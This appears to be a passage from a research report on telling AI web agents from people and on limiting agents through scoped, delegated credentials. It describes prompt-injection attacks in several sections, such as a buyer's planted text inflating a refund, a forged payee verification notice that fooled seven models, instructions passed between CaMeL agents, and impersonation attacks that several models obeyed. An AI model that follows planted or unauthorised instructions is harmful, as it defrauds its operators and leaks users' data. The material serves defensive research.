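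Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria also compared their detector, FP-Agent, with Cloudflare's free service. They switched on both of Cloudflare's controls against AI bots and sent the seven agents back to the site. FP-Agent detected all seven, but Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six completed their tasks. Manus was in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it had identified itself.

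The comparison favours FP-Agent, because the researchers trained it on those seven agents and on that website. Cloudflare's free controls are largely for crawlers, and the test didn't cover its paid products. Still, the result shows that a site owner who turns on "Block AI Bots" may still admit most AI agents.

A second laboratory got a similar result. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested six agents, 30 people and three conventional crawlers on their own website, and identified all of them correctly using network data, browser data and behaviour. The results were much worse early in a visit, with an F1 score only a little above 0.6 after the visitor's first three requests.

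Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, looked for the smallest amount of data needed to detect an agent. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser through Playwright, a common automation tool, and compared them with sessions from people and simulated sessions from conventional bots. They first trained four classifiers with only two categories, human and bot. Three of these labelled between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. After the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their classifiers caught every agent session in all 30 training runs, as well as every session in which the researchers had disguised the agent's behaviour. Two measurements of behaviour were enough to detect the agent.

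Choudhary and colleagues expected to recognise AI agents by their rhythm, with a pause while the model reasons and then a burst of actions. They designed four measurements to capture this, but the detector worked just as well without them. The two measurements it needed describe the mouse and click events that reach the page. Playwright generates these events differently from a physical mouse, and the difference doesn't depend on how the model reasons. The researchers therefore concluded that they were detecting automation software rather than AI.

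Choudhary and colleagues' detector might mistake a simple script with no AI in it for an AI agent if the script ran through the same tool. It might also label an AI agent as a person if the agent used different software, and they acknowledge that it would probably miss some such agents. They tested only one model and one tool. Their human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs, but detection stayed perfect when they removed the measurements that might have reflected the difference in tasks.

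Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues reported in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (November 2026) that an agent they had built to evade detection passed every check in their own benchmark. The near-perfect scores in the earlier studies are therefore best read as scores against ordinary agents, most of which weren't trying to avoid detection.

### What laboratory rates can't show about live traffic

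In their experiment, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria gave every participant and agent a separate web address, so they knew which visitors were human and could check each of the classifier's labels. A ticket seller can't check labels this way because it doesn't know which of its visitors are human. Some of the people it wrongly rejects will complain, but many will just leave.

The studies also include too few people to measure a small false-positive rate. Besides their reading challenge, Xu and Li tested a behavioural detector with 12 human participants, and it correctly identified all 24 human visits. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of people would still have a 29% chance of getting 24 independent visits right. With 56 people, as in the FP-Agent study, that chance would fall to about 6%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, a researcher would need about 300 different people and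 no errors. Repeat visits by the same person add little, since a browser that sets off the detector once will probably do so again.

The 56 undergraduates do not represent everyone who uses the web, as Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria acknowledge. They say they only wanted to know whether people and agents differ. A site that plans to refuse service also needs to know about older people, people with disabilities, people on old phones and people whose employers restrict their browsers.

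The agents will also change over time. ChatGPT Agent's browser data changed during the FP-Agent study, probably because OpenAI had updated the product. The classifier's only categories were "human" and seven known agents, so it had none for a new agent. These studies measured how accurately the detectors applied labels, not whether the agents did harm, so they can't test the redundancy condition.

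Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular websites with four configurations of automated browser. Of these sites, 15.2% blocked the browser that ran without a visible window, and about 7% blocked each of the others. The researchers attributed 82% of the blocks to bot detection. Because every visitor was automated, the study doesn't measure how often sites mistake people for bots. It does show that whether a site blocks a visitor can depend on the browser's set-up rather than the visitor's purpose.

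The blocks also hinder research on privacy and security, which relies on automated browsers. The sites that block these browsers aren't a random sample, so researchers can't easily correct for their absence. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 measurement papers and found that 83% didn't mention the problem.

### From error rates to flagged people

A high detection rate can be worthless by itself. A classifier that Choudhary and colleagues trained on one measurement caught every agent, but only because it labeled every visitor an agent, so two thirds of its flags were wrong. To judge a detector, a site also needs to know its false-positive rate and the share of visitors who are agents.

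Suppose that a site has a million sessions, of which 5% come from AI agents. Its detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. (These numbers are invented. Cloudflare put AI bots at 8.7% of web-page traffic in 2025, according to Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, but that includes crawlers.)

1. There are 50,000 agent sessions and 950,000 human ones.
2. The detector catches 95% of the 50,000, which is 47,500, and misses 2,500.
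3. It also flags 1% of the 950,000, which is 9,500 people.
4. Of the 57,000 flagged sessions, 9,500 are human, or about one in six.

The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Agents' share of sessions | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Agents caught | Agents missed | People flagged | People as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 9,500 | 17% |
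| 5% | 20% | 1% | 10,000 | 40,000 | 9,500 | 49% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 47,500 | 50% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 | 51% |

If agents learn to hide and the detection rate falls to 20%, about half of the flagged sessions are human. The same happens if the detection rate holds but the false-positive rate is 5%, which a study of 56 people can barely rule out. It also happens if agents are rarer than the site thought.

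Many of the agents in the "caught" column would have done no harm. Suppose that one in ten works for a scalper and the rest are like Maria's. In the first row, only about one in twelve of the sessions the detector stops would then be a scalper's. It would stop 4,750 sessions for scalpers, 42,750 for customers who sent an agent, and 9,500 for customers who came in person.

A site can give flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them, so that people flagged by mistake can still get in. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), a study of a detector that looks for inconsistent browser details, recommends this. In the first row, if people solve 85% of puzzles and get three attempts, only about 30 of the 9,500 flagged people fail to get in. But if agents solve 40%, 37,240 of the 47,500 flagged agents also get in, and the site stops only about 21% of all agents even though its detector catches 95%.

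### Who gets flagged

The figure of 30 people is based on the assumption that those flagged are as good at CAPTCHAs as anyone else. But some of the people most likely to be flagged are also the least able to solve the CAPTCHA that follows.

Blind people often use screen readers, which turn the text on a page into speech or braille but can't interpret distorted text or a grid of pictures. Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) reports that screen-reader users in a 2023–24 WebAIM survey named CAPTCHA as the most problematic thing they encountered, ahead of ambiguous links and missing image descriptions. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the web's main standards body, discusses alternatives.

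Background detectors let most people skip the puzzle, but they may not do so for people with disabilities. Friendly Captcha's *Cloudflare Turnstile Accessibility* says that screen-reader extensions, non-standard browser features and strict security settings can all trigger repeated checks in Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for the traditional CAPTCHA, and that people with disabilities often have such set-ups. A person caught in a loop of checks may lose access to the service. Friendly Captcha sells a competing product, and its claim that people with disabilities often have these set-ups needs independent measurement. The claim is plausible, though, because detectors look for unusual browsers and assistive software can make a browser unusual.

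*FP-Inconsistent* reports a low but non-zero false-positive rate on real users and describes privacy tools that could set off its detector. It suggests storing a cookie once someone has passed a CAPTCHA, so they don't have to keep solving new ones. This would help most people, but not those who delete their cookies to protect their privacy.

Shared internet addresses are another source of harm. People usually choose to use a VPN or proxy, but internet providers also put many customers behind one address, often without their knowledge. They do this because the older type of address has run out. Giotsas and Fayed studied this practice at Cloudflare in *One IP address, many users*. Hundreds or thousands of people can share one address, and the practice is most common in Africa and parts of Asia, where providers received fewer addresses.

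Cloudflare's bot detector didn't seem to penalise these people. It labelled a median of 4.8% of requests from the providers' shared addresses as bots, compared with 4.7% for other addresses, and the average was lower for the shared ones. But websites that use Cloudflare rate-limited the shared addresses three times as often as the others. Giotsas and Fayed think this is probably because many people's requests add up at a single address.

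This finding also counts against a crude form of actor-neutral authorization, in which a site limits requests by address. A limit of 100 requests an hour per address applies to humans and AI alike, but one heavy user can lock out a whole neighbourhood that shares the address. The limit has to apply to a principal or a credential rather than an address. A site that replaces its detector with address limits could treat some people worse.

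### The case for continued detection

Companies that sell detection accept part of this criticism. In *Beyond the Bot-or-Not Binary*, written for HUMAN, which sells bot detection, Gruss, Smith and Norton (2026) say that "bot or not" is no longer enough to decide access, since an agent on a sign-up page may be acting on a person's instructions. They want sites to consider who is behind a visit, what it is for and how the visitor behaves. But they also say that detection "becomes more important as automation grows more adaptive and harder to interpret".

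HUMAN has an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument has some merit. Gruss and colleagues point out that a declared purpose is only a starting point, because a visitor can claim one purpose and pursue another. Credentials are limited in a similar way. If planted text redirects Maria's agent, the token stays valid, and only the agent's behaviour reveals the problem. A site therefore has good reason to keep monitoring behaviour after checking a credential.

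That kind of monitoring doesn't require a human-or-AI label, however. The same alarm could also catch a thief who uses Maria's password to buy seats she would never choose. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria argue more directly for detecting AI agents as such, because declarations are voluntary and some agents, such as Comet, don't identify themselves. But this makes detection necessary only if the site needs a rule specific to AI agents.

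Advertising may be the clearest case where a site needs to tell people from AI agents. Gruss and colleagues note that sites funded by ads depend on the value of human attention. An advertiser who pays for a thousand people to see an ad doesn't want to pay for a thousand agents loading the page. No quota or spending cap solves this, because even well-behaved agents make the advertiser's figures wrong. But the site can still let agents in and leave their visits out of the advertiser's bill.

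Detectors are also better suited to counting than to refusing. Suppose that a detector with detection rate d and false-positive rate f flags F sessions out of N. The site can then estimate the true number of agents as

(F − fN) / (d − f)

In the worked example this is (57,000 − 10,000) / 0.94 = 50,000. The detector made 12,000 mistakes, but the total is correct because the formula adjusts for the error rates. A live site would know its error rates only roughly, so its estimate would be rough too, but that may be good enough for an advertising bill or for deciding how many servers to rent. The site can't correct refusals this way, because the formula doesn't identify which 9,500 of the 57,000 flagged sessions are human.

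## Experiments on whether scoped credentials contain an AI agent

If a site can't rely on a detector to refuse AI agents, it has to rely on each credential's limits to prevent harm. Since 2025, researchers have tested such limits by planting hostile text where an agent will read it. For most tests, they report both attack success, which is the share of attacks that cause the intended harm, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes. The second figure matters because limits that block every action would stop every attack but make the agent useless.

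### A valid credential and a wrong refund

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, a benchmark from Amazon, describe an agent that settles disputes for an online marketplace. With an invented refund limit added, the attack goes like this:

1. The marketplace tells the agent to resolve a complaint about a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the order record, which authorizes $899.99.
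2. The agent reads the buyer's evidence, as it has to. The buyer has written there that company policy adds a $175 repair cost.
3. The agent believes this and requests a refund of $1,074.99.
4. The payment system checks the request. The credential is valid, its scope includes refunds, and the amount is below the agent's $2,000 limit.
5. The marketplace pays $175 too much.

Nobody stole a credential, and the agent stayed within its assigned task. Capabilities can't stop this kind of confused deputy. A human clerk who believed the buyer would have caused the same loss with the same credential.

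Zhang and colleagues count planted text as an attack when it tries to influence a decision that its author has no authority over. For example, a buyer can explain why she wants a refund but can't set the amount. They built 90 cases from office work, software maintenance and marketplace disputes, and ran them on five models. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average. False claims about the rules worked more often (21.2%) than text that pushed the agent directly towards the attacker's goal (15.0%).

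### What a credential proves about an agent

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026), a review of about 80 sources, explains why step 4 didn't help. It found that current standards authenticate the "container" of an agent's identity, such as a token or certificate, but not the model, its instructions or the intent behind its next action. Even the strictest system it describes, which inspects a running program before issuing it a short-lived certificate, establishes only that a trusted program is making the request. Planted text can then redirect that program.

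One proposal they discuss would put a fingerprint of the model and its software version into the agent's identity document, so that changing the model would invalidate the identity. A site could then tell when an agent's past record no longer applies. The fingerprint wouldn't have stopped the refund, because the model hadn't changed.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that AI agents need identity systems designed from first principles. That may be right for copying and model changes, which have no human equivalent. But proof of identity doesn't predict what a person or an AI agent will do next, so the remedy for both is to check each action when it is requested, as Surapani and colleagues also recommend.

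### aiAuthZ

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, July 2026 preprint) describes a gateway that checks each action an AI agent takes on a separate machine. The agent has no credentials for that machine, so planted text can't make the agent rewrite its own rules.

Each user's software signs every message with that user's secret key. The signature covers the user's identity, the session, a fingerprint of the message, the time and a random number. The gateway rejects a message if the signature is wrong, the number has appeared before, or the time is more than five minutes off. Each action the agent requests must carry the identifier of the latest verified message, which also expires.

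The gateway uses that identifier to look up the person behind the request. It checks whether the person's role allows the tool, whether details such as the file, web address or recipient follow the rules, and whether the request would exceed a rate limit. It logs each decision in a chain that reveals later edits.

Kodathala adapted eight attacks from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing live agents. In several of these attacks, someone without authority gives the agent orders or poses as its owner. Kodathala ran each attack five times per model on 15 models, and counted a model as failing an attack if it requested the dangerous action in any of the five runs. Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three each. Qwen3 Max refused one of the four it completed. The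 gateway blocked every dangerous action the models requested, taking at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision.

That zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kodathala told the gateway that the caller was not the owner, and the policy denied non-owners the tools that every attack needed. Kodathala acknowledges that such a policy blocks these attacks by definition. The experiment does show that the gateway applied its rule the same way whichever model made the request.

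Two comparisons are more informative. A content classifier, which looks for harmful text, flagged only four of the eight attacks, because the attacks read like ordinary requests. They were wrong because of who was asking. Kodathala also tried three designs on nine of the *Agents of Chaos* cases:

| Design | Cases blocked |
|---|---|
| Rules on actions, plus a verified sender for each message | 9 of 9 |
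| Rules on actions only | 4 of 9 |
| Delegation tokens only | 0 of 9 |

The first two designs differed on five cases, all of which involved somebody posing as someone else. To stop these impersonations, the gateway had to identify which person was asking, but not whether the sender was human or AI. Kodathala wrote the two simpler designs for this test, so the results compare components rather than rival products.

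Verifying the sender doesn't help when planted text redirects an agent during its owner's session, because the agent then acts with the owner's authority. Kodathala tested this with the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated jobs with planted attacks. Two models were each tested on 20 pairings of a task with an attack. No attack succeeded against either model even without the gateway, so the gateway had no successful attacks to prevent. Its list of known payees blocked seven requests that served the attacker. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%.

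The gateway also controls only the requests that reach it. When Kodathala left two agent programs with their own file, command and web tools, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway.

### Attacks written for prize money

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a larger experiment that replayed 4,371 attacks against 14 models that controlled payments at a simulated bank. People had written the attacks to win money in a public contest. Uchibeke's company makes the external check that the experiment tested.

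Under policies that allowed some recipients and forbade others, money reached a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 trials without the check and in none of 69,297 with it. The check still allowed payments to permitted recipients in 25,370 trials. In the most successful group of attacks, the attackers pasted in a forged notice that the recipient had passed verification. The notice fooled seven models but couldn't affect the check, which compares the actual recipient with a list.

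The result is less reassuring about payments within the scope. At the level with the most detailed payment rules, models without the check requested a payment in 79.4% of trials, almost always to the one allowed recipient. The instructions told the models to make such payments if the paperwork was in order, so these requests weren't necessarily failures. But as Uchibeke points out, a permitted recipient doesn't make a payment legitimate. Someone who could profit from payments to an approved supplier would have had little trouble getting past this check. The experiment also included no ordinary customers, so it doesn't measure how many honest payments the check would stop.

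An earlier paper, *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), reported that contestants succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. According to *APort Vault*, the restrictive policy gave the agent no permission to pay anybody, so those 879 attempts show that software can enforce a ban. They don't show that a scope broad enough to be useful is safe.

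### Progent and CaMeL

Progent and CaMeL, two defences from 2025, fit an agent's permissions to each task and enforce them outside the model.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns the user's request into a short list of rules, each naming a tool and the values it may receive. Suppose Maria asks her agent to summarize her email and post the summary to her own chat account. The rules let the agent read 20 emails and send a chat message to Maria. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward her inbox to a stranger and the agent tries to follow it, ordinary software blocks the attempt because no rule covers sending email.

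The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. A logic solver determines whether each change narrows or widens the agent's permissions. Progent applies narrower rules automatically and requires approval for wider ones, which made up 6% of changes in testing. With every wider rule approved automatically, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. Shi and colleagues report little loss in performance on ordinary tasks. When a person reviewed the rules instead, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero, but people who approve many requests may stop reading them.

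CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, limits how much planted text can affect an agent's work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL splits the work between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The second reads emails and web pages but can't use any tools. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and can refuse, for example, to send private data to an unauthorized recipient. Planted text can change a value in the program but can't add a step. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance.

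Later evaluations were less favourable. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) compared CaMeL with its own defence, and Zhang and colleagues tested both CaMeL and Progent on their 90 cases.

| Defence | Test | Attack success, without and with | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, by Shi and colleagues | 39.9%, 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent | Altered details, by Zhang and colleagues | 17.0%, 15.4% | 95.3%, 74.9% |
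| CaMeL | AgentDojo, by Li and colleagues | 21.2%, 0% | 66.3%, 43.1% |
| CaMeL | Long multi-step attacks, by Li and colleagues | 76.3%, 35.2% | 62.4%, 40.1% |
| CaMeL | Altered details, by Zhang and colleagues | 17.0%, 1.3% | 95.3%, 13.3% |

Progent did well against attacks that needed a tool the task didn't. The attacks by Zhang and colleagues mostly use the right tool with a wrong amount, recipient or message. In a closer look at two models, Progent blocked only 5 of 64 harmful requests from one and 3 of 52 from the other.

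CaMeL, by contrast, stops most attacks but has trouble with tasks whose next step depends on something the agent reads along the way, such as a checkout page that asks it to log in first. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan like this. They wrote 60 tasks that all do, and CaMeL's completion rate dropped severely. Progent also completed far fewer tasks, because accurate rules are harder to write when an agent has more tools. The 13.3% in the table may partly reflect the policies that Zhang and colleagues wrote for CaMeL, but *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a smaller test, with 2.5% attack success and 27.5% of tasks completed.

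Filters that remove suspicious text before the agent reads it offered a better trade-off in both of those tests. In the smaller test, one filter allowed 7.5% of attacks and kept task completion at 90%. In the Amazon test, another allowed 6.6% of attacks and kept task completion at 98.0%. That second filter allowed 12.1% of attacks that used false statements of fact, but only 2.4% of those aimed at the agent's goal. Filters can supplement a scope but can't replace it, because they make attacks less likely to succeed without capping the loss when one does.

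CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents delegate. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The applicant database contained planted instructions to send the data to an outside email address. The first two agents treated these instructions as data. But the second put its summary inside a plain-language instruction to the third, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the data out. All three agents ran CaMeL, but without its optional rules on data. In a larger set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with an extension that passes instructions and data separately. Agents therefore need to pass on a record of where the data came from, as well as narrowing authority at each handover.

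### How fine a scope has to be

If the payment system took the refund amount from the order record, or refused any amount that differed from it, the attack would fail even after deceiving an AI agent or a human clerk. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of check, in which each important value may come only from a source with authority to set it.

*ToolFence* includes an experiment on how much each added restriction contributes. Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorized requests and 227 legitimate ones, then tightened the permissions in four steps:

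| Permission limited by | Unauthorized requests still allowed |
|---|---|
| Tool | 254 of 285 |
| Tool and source of each value | 231 |
| Tool, source and stage of the task | 118 |
| Tool, source, stage and number of uses | 5 |

No step blocked a legitimate request. A scope that only lists tools, as many access tokens do, would have stopped about one unauthorized request in nine. But the researchers added many of the wrong-stage and repeat-use requests themselves, so the table can't show which restriction would matter most in practice. In the last five cases, the user's request identified the attacker's account as a new landlord's. No check on the source of a value can catch that, because the account came from the user, who had been deceived.

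Narrow scopes are hardest to write for agents with general-purpose tools. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one tool, a command line that can read files, install software and contact other machines. Attacks using planted text succeeded in 19.6% of trials on average across 19 models, and in 41.9% for the most vulnerable model. A rule that allows or forbids the command line as a whole is useless here, so the operator has to restrict what commands can access.

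All these percentages depend on the attacks and tasks that researchers chose. Real attackers can study a defence and repeat whatever works, so a 1% attack success rate in a test doesn't mean that a deployed agent will obey one in a hundred malicious emails. In *APort Vault*, one contestant's session accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden payments. The tests are more useful for identifying which kinds of harm a scope can't stop than for predicting how often harm will happen.

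### Stolen credentials

So far, the agent holding the credential has been the one it was issued to. But a bearer token works for anyone who steals it, human or AI, so checking whether the holder is human or AI wouldn't keep thieves out. The system needs evidence that it issued the credential to the holder.

Many organizations don't have that evidence. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software. Anyone who copies a key can use it, and the log won't show which agent or thief used it.

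The simplest protection is a short token lifetime. Suppose a thief can make one request a second. If the token lasts a year and nobody notices the theft for 30 days, the thief can make about 2.6 million requests, compared with at most 900 if the token lasts 15 minutes. Even 900 requests may be enough to copy a customer list, and a thief who still has access to where the agent stores its tokens can take the next one.

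Proof of possession makes a copied token useless by itself. The issuer ties the token to a private key that the agent holds. For every request, the agent uses the key to sign the type of request, the address, the time and a one-time number. A thief who finds the token in a log or intercepts a request can't produce the next signature. But if the key is an ordinary file on the agent's server, a thief who breaks into the server can copy both the token and the key.

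Keeping the key in a security chip prevents a thief from using it elsewhere, because the chip creates the signatures itself and doesn't release the key. Otsuka and colleagues note that hardware is also needed to enforce that only one instance of an agent is running. But an intruder who controls the agent's machine can still request signatures from the chip, and so can an agent redirected by planted text.

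A token vault keeps the credential away from the agent. The agent sends the vault a reference, and the vault either makes the request itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call. aiAuthZ includes a vault that releases a secret only after the gateway has approved the action. An intruder on the agent's machine finds no lasting credential to steal, but can still make any request that the vault would accept from the agent. The vault also becomes a more valuable target because it holds everyone's credentials.

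| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Use of an old token | Fast misuse before expiry; repeated theft |
| Proof of possession | Use of a copied token without its key | Theft of the key as well |
| Hardware-held key | Copying the key | Use of the key through the agent's own machine |
| Token vault | Theft of lasting credentials from the agent | Requests through the agent; a break-in at the vault |

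These protections follow from how the credentials work, but none of the experiments above measured how often thieves get around them. Combining a hardware-held key with a 15-minute token means an intruder has to stay on the agent's machine to keep using the agent's authority, so the operator can look for the intruder there and cut off their access.

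## Deployed credentials that record who acted for whom

An operator can cut off a misused agent only if its records show which agent made the request. Often they don't, because the agent is using a person's credential.

The quickest way to let an agent use a service is to give it a personal access token, a long-lived password that the service issues to a user for software to use. Deville's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* gives the example of the code-hosting site GitHub, which attributes the actions to "alice@company.com" and cannot identify which of Alice's agents took them. Deville estimates that a company of 100 employees using three AI assistants might run 3,000 agent instances a day.

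Suppose Maria's expense agent reads a hotel invoice at 2:14 one morning, and planted text gets it to claim $90 for a taxi ride that never happened. The claims system could log this in either of two ways:

| Log field | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:07 | 02:14:07 |
| Action | Submit claim 4471, $90 | Submit claim 4471, $90 |
| On whose authority | maria@example.com | maria@example.com |
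| Who acted | maria@example.com | expense-agent-03 |
| Credential | Maria's personal token | Agent's token, expires 02:28 |

The impersonation entry doesn't show that an agent was involved, so the finance department will probably question Maria, who can't easily prove that she was asleep. A dishonest employee could also exploit this gap by filing a false claim and blaming an agent. To stop the agent, the department would have to revoke Maria's token, which would also stop every other program that uses it. With the delegation entry, the department can revoke only that agent's access and look for other claims it filed.

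### OAuth token exchange

OAuth already has a way to produce the delegation entry. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a specification also known as RFC 8693, describe how a program trades one token for another. For the expense claim, it works like this:

1. Maria signs in and gets a token that identifies her. This is the subject token.
2. The agent has a token that identifies the agent. This is the actor token.
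3. The agent sends both to the company's authorization server and asks for a token that it can use at the claims service.
4. The server validates both tokens and checks whether this agent may act for Maria. Her token can include a "may_act" entry that names the agent.
5. The server issues a new token with Maria as the subject and the agent in an entry called "act", short for "actor".
6. The claims service checks the new token and its scope, then logs both names.

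In simplified form, the new token contains:

```
sub:    maria@example.com
act:    expense-agent-03
scope:  submit claims
exp:    02:28
```

Several of these parts are optional:

| Part | Required? | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject token | Yes | The server rejects the request |
| Actor token | No | The new token can only impersonate Maria |
| "act" in the new token | The server decides | The token identifies only Maria |
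| "may_act" in Maria's token | No | The server needs another rule for who may act for her |
| Proof of which program is asking | The operator decides | A thief may be able to trade a stolen token for others |

A company can therefore follow the specification and still have logs that list only Maria. An auditor would have to look at the tokens themselves. Under this standard, the server can also restrict what the agent may do by limiting an impersonating token's scope and lifetime, but the token still does not identify the agent.

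The "act" entry identifies an actor without classifying it. In one example in the specification, an administrator acts for a user, and in another the actor is a backend service. The entry can identify an AI agent in the same way. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft from April, points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to classify the type of actor, and proposes one. For now, a standard delegation record can show that expense-agent-03 acted for Maria without stating that expense-agent-03 is an AI.

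### Chains of agents

If the expense agent delegates reading receipts to a second agent, the server can nest one "act" entry inside another. The outer entry identifies the current actor, and the inner entry identifies the previous one. Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions only on the main entries and the current actor, with earlier actors included for information.

The claims service can't take the earlier agents' rights into account, so a company has to apply the intersection rule at the authorization server, by narrowing the scope each time the server issues a token. If the server doesn't narrow it, the second agent may get the right to submit claims when it only needed to read receipts, and the list of names in the token won't prevent that.

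The list may not be reliable evidence either. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) says the standard lacks common rules for preserving and validating a chain over several exchanges. The draft proposes six ways to do this, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose.

Cancelling a chain is harder still, because a token exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one. Revoking Maria's original token may not revoke the tokens that agents obtained with it. Revocation is a largely unsolved problem in these systems, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. The problem is worst with token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, which let an agent create a narrower token for another agent without contacting the issuer. This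 is fast and works offline, but the issuer may have no record of which tokens exist.

One remedy is for identity providers to broadcast revocations to every service involved. Another is to limit how many times an agent can use a credential. A token valid for one claim is harmless after that claim, even if the revocation never arrives. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a cap on uses stopped most of the requests that the other restrictions had let through, which gives some support for such limits.

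A record of who acted doesn't by itself stop a bad action, as Kodathala's test of delegation tokens showed.

### How the Model Context Protocol identifies clients

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. An app such as Claude Desktop contains an MCP client, which connects to MCP servers that offer tools for tasks like searching a database or posting to GitHub. The original design had no authentication, but its developers later adopted OAuth 2.1.

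South describes two ways for a server to find out which client is calling. One is dynamic client registration, in which a client new to the server asks for an ID and gets one. This is convenient when thousands of clients and servers have to work together, but the registration doesn't have to identify a developer or company. The server ends up with many anonymous clients, and an attacker can overload it by registering more.

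In the alternative approach, the client's developer publishes a description of the client at a web address, and the address serves as the client's ID. The server fetches the description before it trusts the client. The ID can be traced to whoever controls the address, so the server's operator has somebody to contact.

Even this ID identifies an app rather than an agent. If Maria runs two agents in the same app, the server gets the same client ID from both, along with Maria's authorization. It can log that Maria used the app, but not which of the two agents deleted a file.

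An MCP server often has to log in to another service, such as GitHub, to do its work. MCP's authorization rules cover the connection between client and server, but not this second login, and in October 2025 developers often wrote their own code for it. If a server uses one shared key for all its users, GitHub's log will contain neither Maria's name nor her agent's, even if the MCP server's own log has both.

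*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. An unused hobby project counts as much as a popular service in these figures, but they still suggest that pasting in a token was the normal way to connect an agent.

Companies that control both ends of the connection are in a better position because their central login system can register each agent, decide which applications it may reach, and remove it when it is no longer needed. Microsoft and Okta sell products for this, and Ganesan reports that corporate login providers have adopted a newer OAuth method for brokering agents' access between applications. South concludes that existing standards work well inside one organization but have serious gaps when an agent crosses into another. Maria's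 expense agent stays inside one organization, but her ticket agent crosses into another.

### What a payment mandate proves

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant for that second situation. The seller doesn't have to trust Maria's agent, because it can check the signed mandate the agent brings.

South describes the 2025 version, which had an Intent Mandate for the user's instructions and a Cart Mandate for the particular purchase. If Maria is present, she approves the cart herself. If she isn't, her agent can generate the Cart Mandate for her, provided the purchase meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate exactly. So if the agent buys the seats while Maria is in a meeting, she has approved the conditions but not those particular seats.

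A valid signature on the conditions is good evidence that someone with Maria's key approved them and that nobody has changed them since. If the conditions allow two seats for at most $200, anyone with the records can confirm that an agent who bought two for $184 stayed within the limits, or that one who bought three did not.

The signature is weaker evidence of what Maria wanted. Suppose she asked for "two good seats together", but the software turned this into "two seats, $200 maximum", and the agent bought two seats behind a pillar, ten rows apart. The mandate would support the seller in a dispute, because the purchase met every condition Maria signed. The mandate would look just as valid if planted text on a resale page had steered the agent to those seats. South wants software to translate plain-language instructions into precise rules. This would make such mistakes easier to contain,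 but the user would still be bound by a translation she may not have read closely.

Some sellers will have no account for Maria. Another protocol, KYAPay, puts verified identity details and payment information into one token, so an agent can sign up and pay in one step. This helps sellers who need to know who they are dealing with, but it also gives Maria's identity to sellers who may not need it, such as a shop that might have sold her the same thing for cash.

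### Web Bot Auth

Payment mandates apply only when an agent buys something, but most visits to a website don't involve a purchase. For ordinary web requests, the IETF is developing Web Bot Auth, in which the operator of an automated client signs its requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a web address.
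2. The agent uses the private key to sign parts of each request. It attaches the signature, a list of the parts it signed, and the address of the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site can log, limit, allow or block the agent under that web address.

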